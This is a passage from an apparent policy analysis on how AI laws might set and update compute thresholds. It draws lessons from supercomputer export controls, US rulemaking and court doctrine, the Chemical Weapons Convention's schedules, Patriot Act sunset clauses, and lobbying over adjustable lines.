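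American export controls on supercomputers are a close precedent for compute thresholds. The government wanted to stop hostile countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it restricted exports of machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the limit hurt American manufacturers without keeping much computing power from anyone. Officials raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then raised it three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. The limit rose 436-fold in nine years, nearly doubling each year on average.

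By then, buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines, however high or low, could still be effective. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006.

Officials who could revise the line corrected the number six times but took years to replace the measure. A training-compute threshold for AI might need either kind of change. If developers need less training compute for the same ability, a regulator can lower the threshold. But if most of a model's ability came from computation during use, no training threshold would separate dangerous models from safe ones. An agency that may change only the number, as under SB 1047, could not fix this.

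The article recommends frequent reviews, faster updating and a statement of purpose in the law's text, so that courts can interpret the proxy in light of that purpose. It acknowledges that agencies often treat existing review requirements as a formality and that there is little evidence on whether purpose statements work. Its examples are all laws that went wrong, so they show how proxies fail but not how often. It grants that a crude proxy can be better than none, since "no vehicles in the park" is easier to follow than a duty not to annoy visitors unreasonably.

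### What slows an American agency

A short clause can authorize updates to a fixed line, but making them is hard in the United States. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule, then wait 30 to 60 days for the rule to take effect. LawAI estimates that the process up to the final rule takes from several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House office reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. If a revision took 18 months while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, the largest runs would be about 11 times as large by the time it took effect.

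Agencies can sometimes go faster by skipping steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded by selling modified chips that fell just outside the limits. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". A new rule came out a year after the first one, but then took effect in less than a week.

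Court decisions have added legal risk to the delay. Federal judges used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now adopt an agency's reading only if they find it persuasive.

LawAI illustrates the change with a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined such motors as those with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so it deferred. A court today would decide for itself what "small" means, unless Congress had told the department to define it. An agency that updated the meaning of "frontier model" without Congress's instruction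 to define it could expect a similar lawsuit.

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022 in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for licensing frontier models, and the department used a compute threshold for ten years. If someone then invented a way to produce equally capable models with very little compute, and the department added a test of capabilities, a skeptical court might rule that Congress had never clearly authorized the expansion, leaving the department to rely on a threshold that no longer tracked capability.

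Congress can avoid much of this by authorizing the agency to change both the number and the measure, and stating the purpose for which it may do so. Even a hurried legislature could write the few sentences this requires if its drafters knew they needed them. A very broad grant of power also carries some risk, because several Supreme Court justices may want to limit how much Congress can delegate. These constraints apply to federal agencies, while a California agency would mostly have to satisfy state courts applying state law.

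### A broad duty behind a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, depends much less on updating. Its central ban covers any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making one, unless the intended use is peaceful and the types and quantities fit that use. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine most of what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. These lists are rules, but the ban itself is a standard, so a chemical missing from the lists is still illegal as a weapon.

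A poisoning in Salisbury, England, tested this arrangement in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. No Novichok was then on the treaty's lists, but the attack still violated the ban. Member countries agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks, their first change to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, it would have had a serious loophole for more than two years after the attack.

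Chlorine shows why the lists are not enough on their own. Industry uses it in huge quantities, so it isn't listed, but the treaty's inspectors concluded that attackers had used it as a weapon in Syria. The broad ban let other governments call those attacks illegal but did not prevent them, and without routine inspections nobody was likely to notice the preparations.

Negotiators spent more than a decade on the convention, so it isn't an example of hurried lawmaking, but its structure could still suit legislators in a hurry. They could write the broad duty first and begin with a short list of things everyone agrees are dangerous, because leaving something off the list would not make it lawful. The drawback is that, outside the list, people would have the usual trouble predicting what a standard requires.

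A catch-all can also cover far more than its drafters intended. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a 1998 American copyright law whose drafters had in mind physical "black boxes" for pirating films and music, but who banned any "technology" or "service" designed for that purpose. Courts applied the ban to computer code and even to web links, which raised questions about free speech.

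The chemical criterion would be hard to apply to AI because it depends on intended purpose. A ton of nerve agent has no plausible peaceful use, so its type and quantity are good evidence of intent. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the same model may help a hospital find a flaw in its network and help a criminal exploit that flaw. So the criterion would probably work better for judging conduct, such as deliberately training a model to attack power grids, than for deciding which models a developer may build.

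### A date on which the law ends

A sunset clause is the easiest of the five to write, since it needs only a date. It can also help a hurried bill pass, because legislators with doubts can tell themselves they will get another vote. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set sixteen of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring provisions permanent. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records. It then extended both repeatedly, sometimes for only a few months, and in 2011 renewed them for four years. At the time, the government was secretly using the business records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The expiry dates had required Congress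 to vote again, but many legislators did not know about the program when they voted.

Later events give more support to sunset clauses. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the program in 2013, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorize it. The provisions lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress restored them the next day in a law that also ended the bulk collection. Once the public knew about the program, the approaching deadline had given reformers leverage. The two provisions expired in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed them, though investigators could still use them in cases that began earlier.

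The two provisions that kept their sunset expired only after more than 18 years. The other 14 lost their sunset while still in force. Legislators who pass a doubtful power because it is temporary should therefore expect it to last, as Britain's "temporary" terrorism laws of 1974 did.

The Patriot Act gave powers to a government that wanted to keep them, whereas an AI law that restricts companies would have wealthy opponents waiting for it to expire. A sunset clause might therefore end a useful law as easily as a bad one. Legislators could reduce that danger by applying the sunset only to the law's numerical threshold. The threshold would lapse unless an agency had reviewed it, but the broad duty would continue. Like Menon's preset triggers for financial emergencies, this would mean deciding in calmer times what happens next.

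### Predictability and lobbying

Changeable lines are harder to plan around than fixed ones. A training run takes two to six months, so if regulators reviewed the threshold twice a year, a developer could start a run below the line and finish above it if the line moved. The power to change a number can create uncertainty even before regulators use it. Since at least the summer of 2025, developers near the European line have had to plan for a change that might come at any time.

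Regulators could avoid most of this unpredictability by holding reviews on fixed dates, announcing changes a few months ahead and applying whatever number was in force when a training run began. A company would then know its obligations before committing its money, even if it didn't know next year's number. Erben and colleagues also advise regulators to take developers' planning horizons into account. A number fixed in a statute isn't perfectly predictable either, since legislators may replace it after the next accident.

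Lobbying is harder to deal with. Every review gives companies another chance to argue for a more convenient line, and they have more to gain from each change than any member of the public. France and Germany openly wanted a higher European threshold for the sake of their own firms. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes a subtler change: an optional test of capabilities alongside compute. Such requests are not necessarily wrong, and Erben and colleagues also recommend a higher threshold.

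Companies lobby over fixed lines too. SB 1047 gained its $100 million cost test after complaints from industry, and SB 53's revenue test rose fivefold before it became law. But a fixed line confines most of the lobbying to the period before the vote, when journalists and voters are paying attention. Lobbying over an adjustable line continues for years, often in technical consultations that few outsiders follow. Requiring officials to publish their evidence and reasons would make a bad change easier to challenge.

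Legislators who mainly fear industry pressure could let officials lower a compute threshold by order but require a vote to raise it. Britain did something similar with dangerous dogs, and owners of harmless animals waited almost six years for relief.
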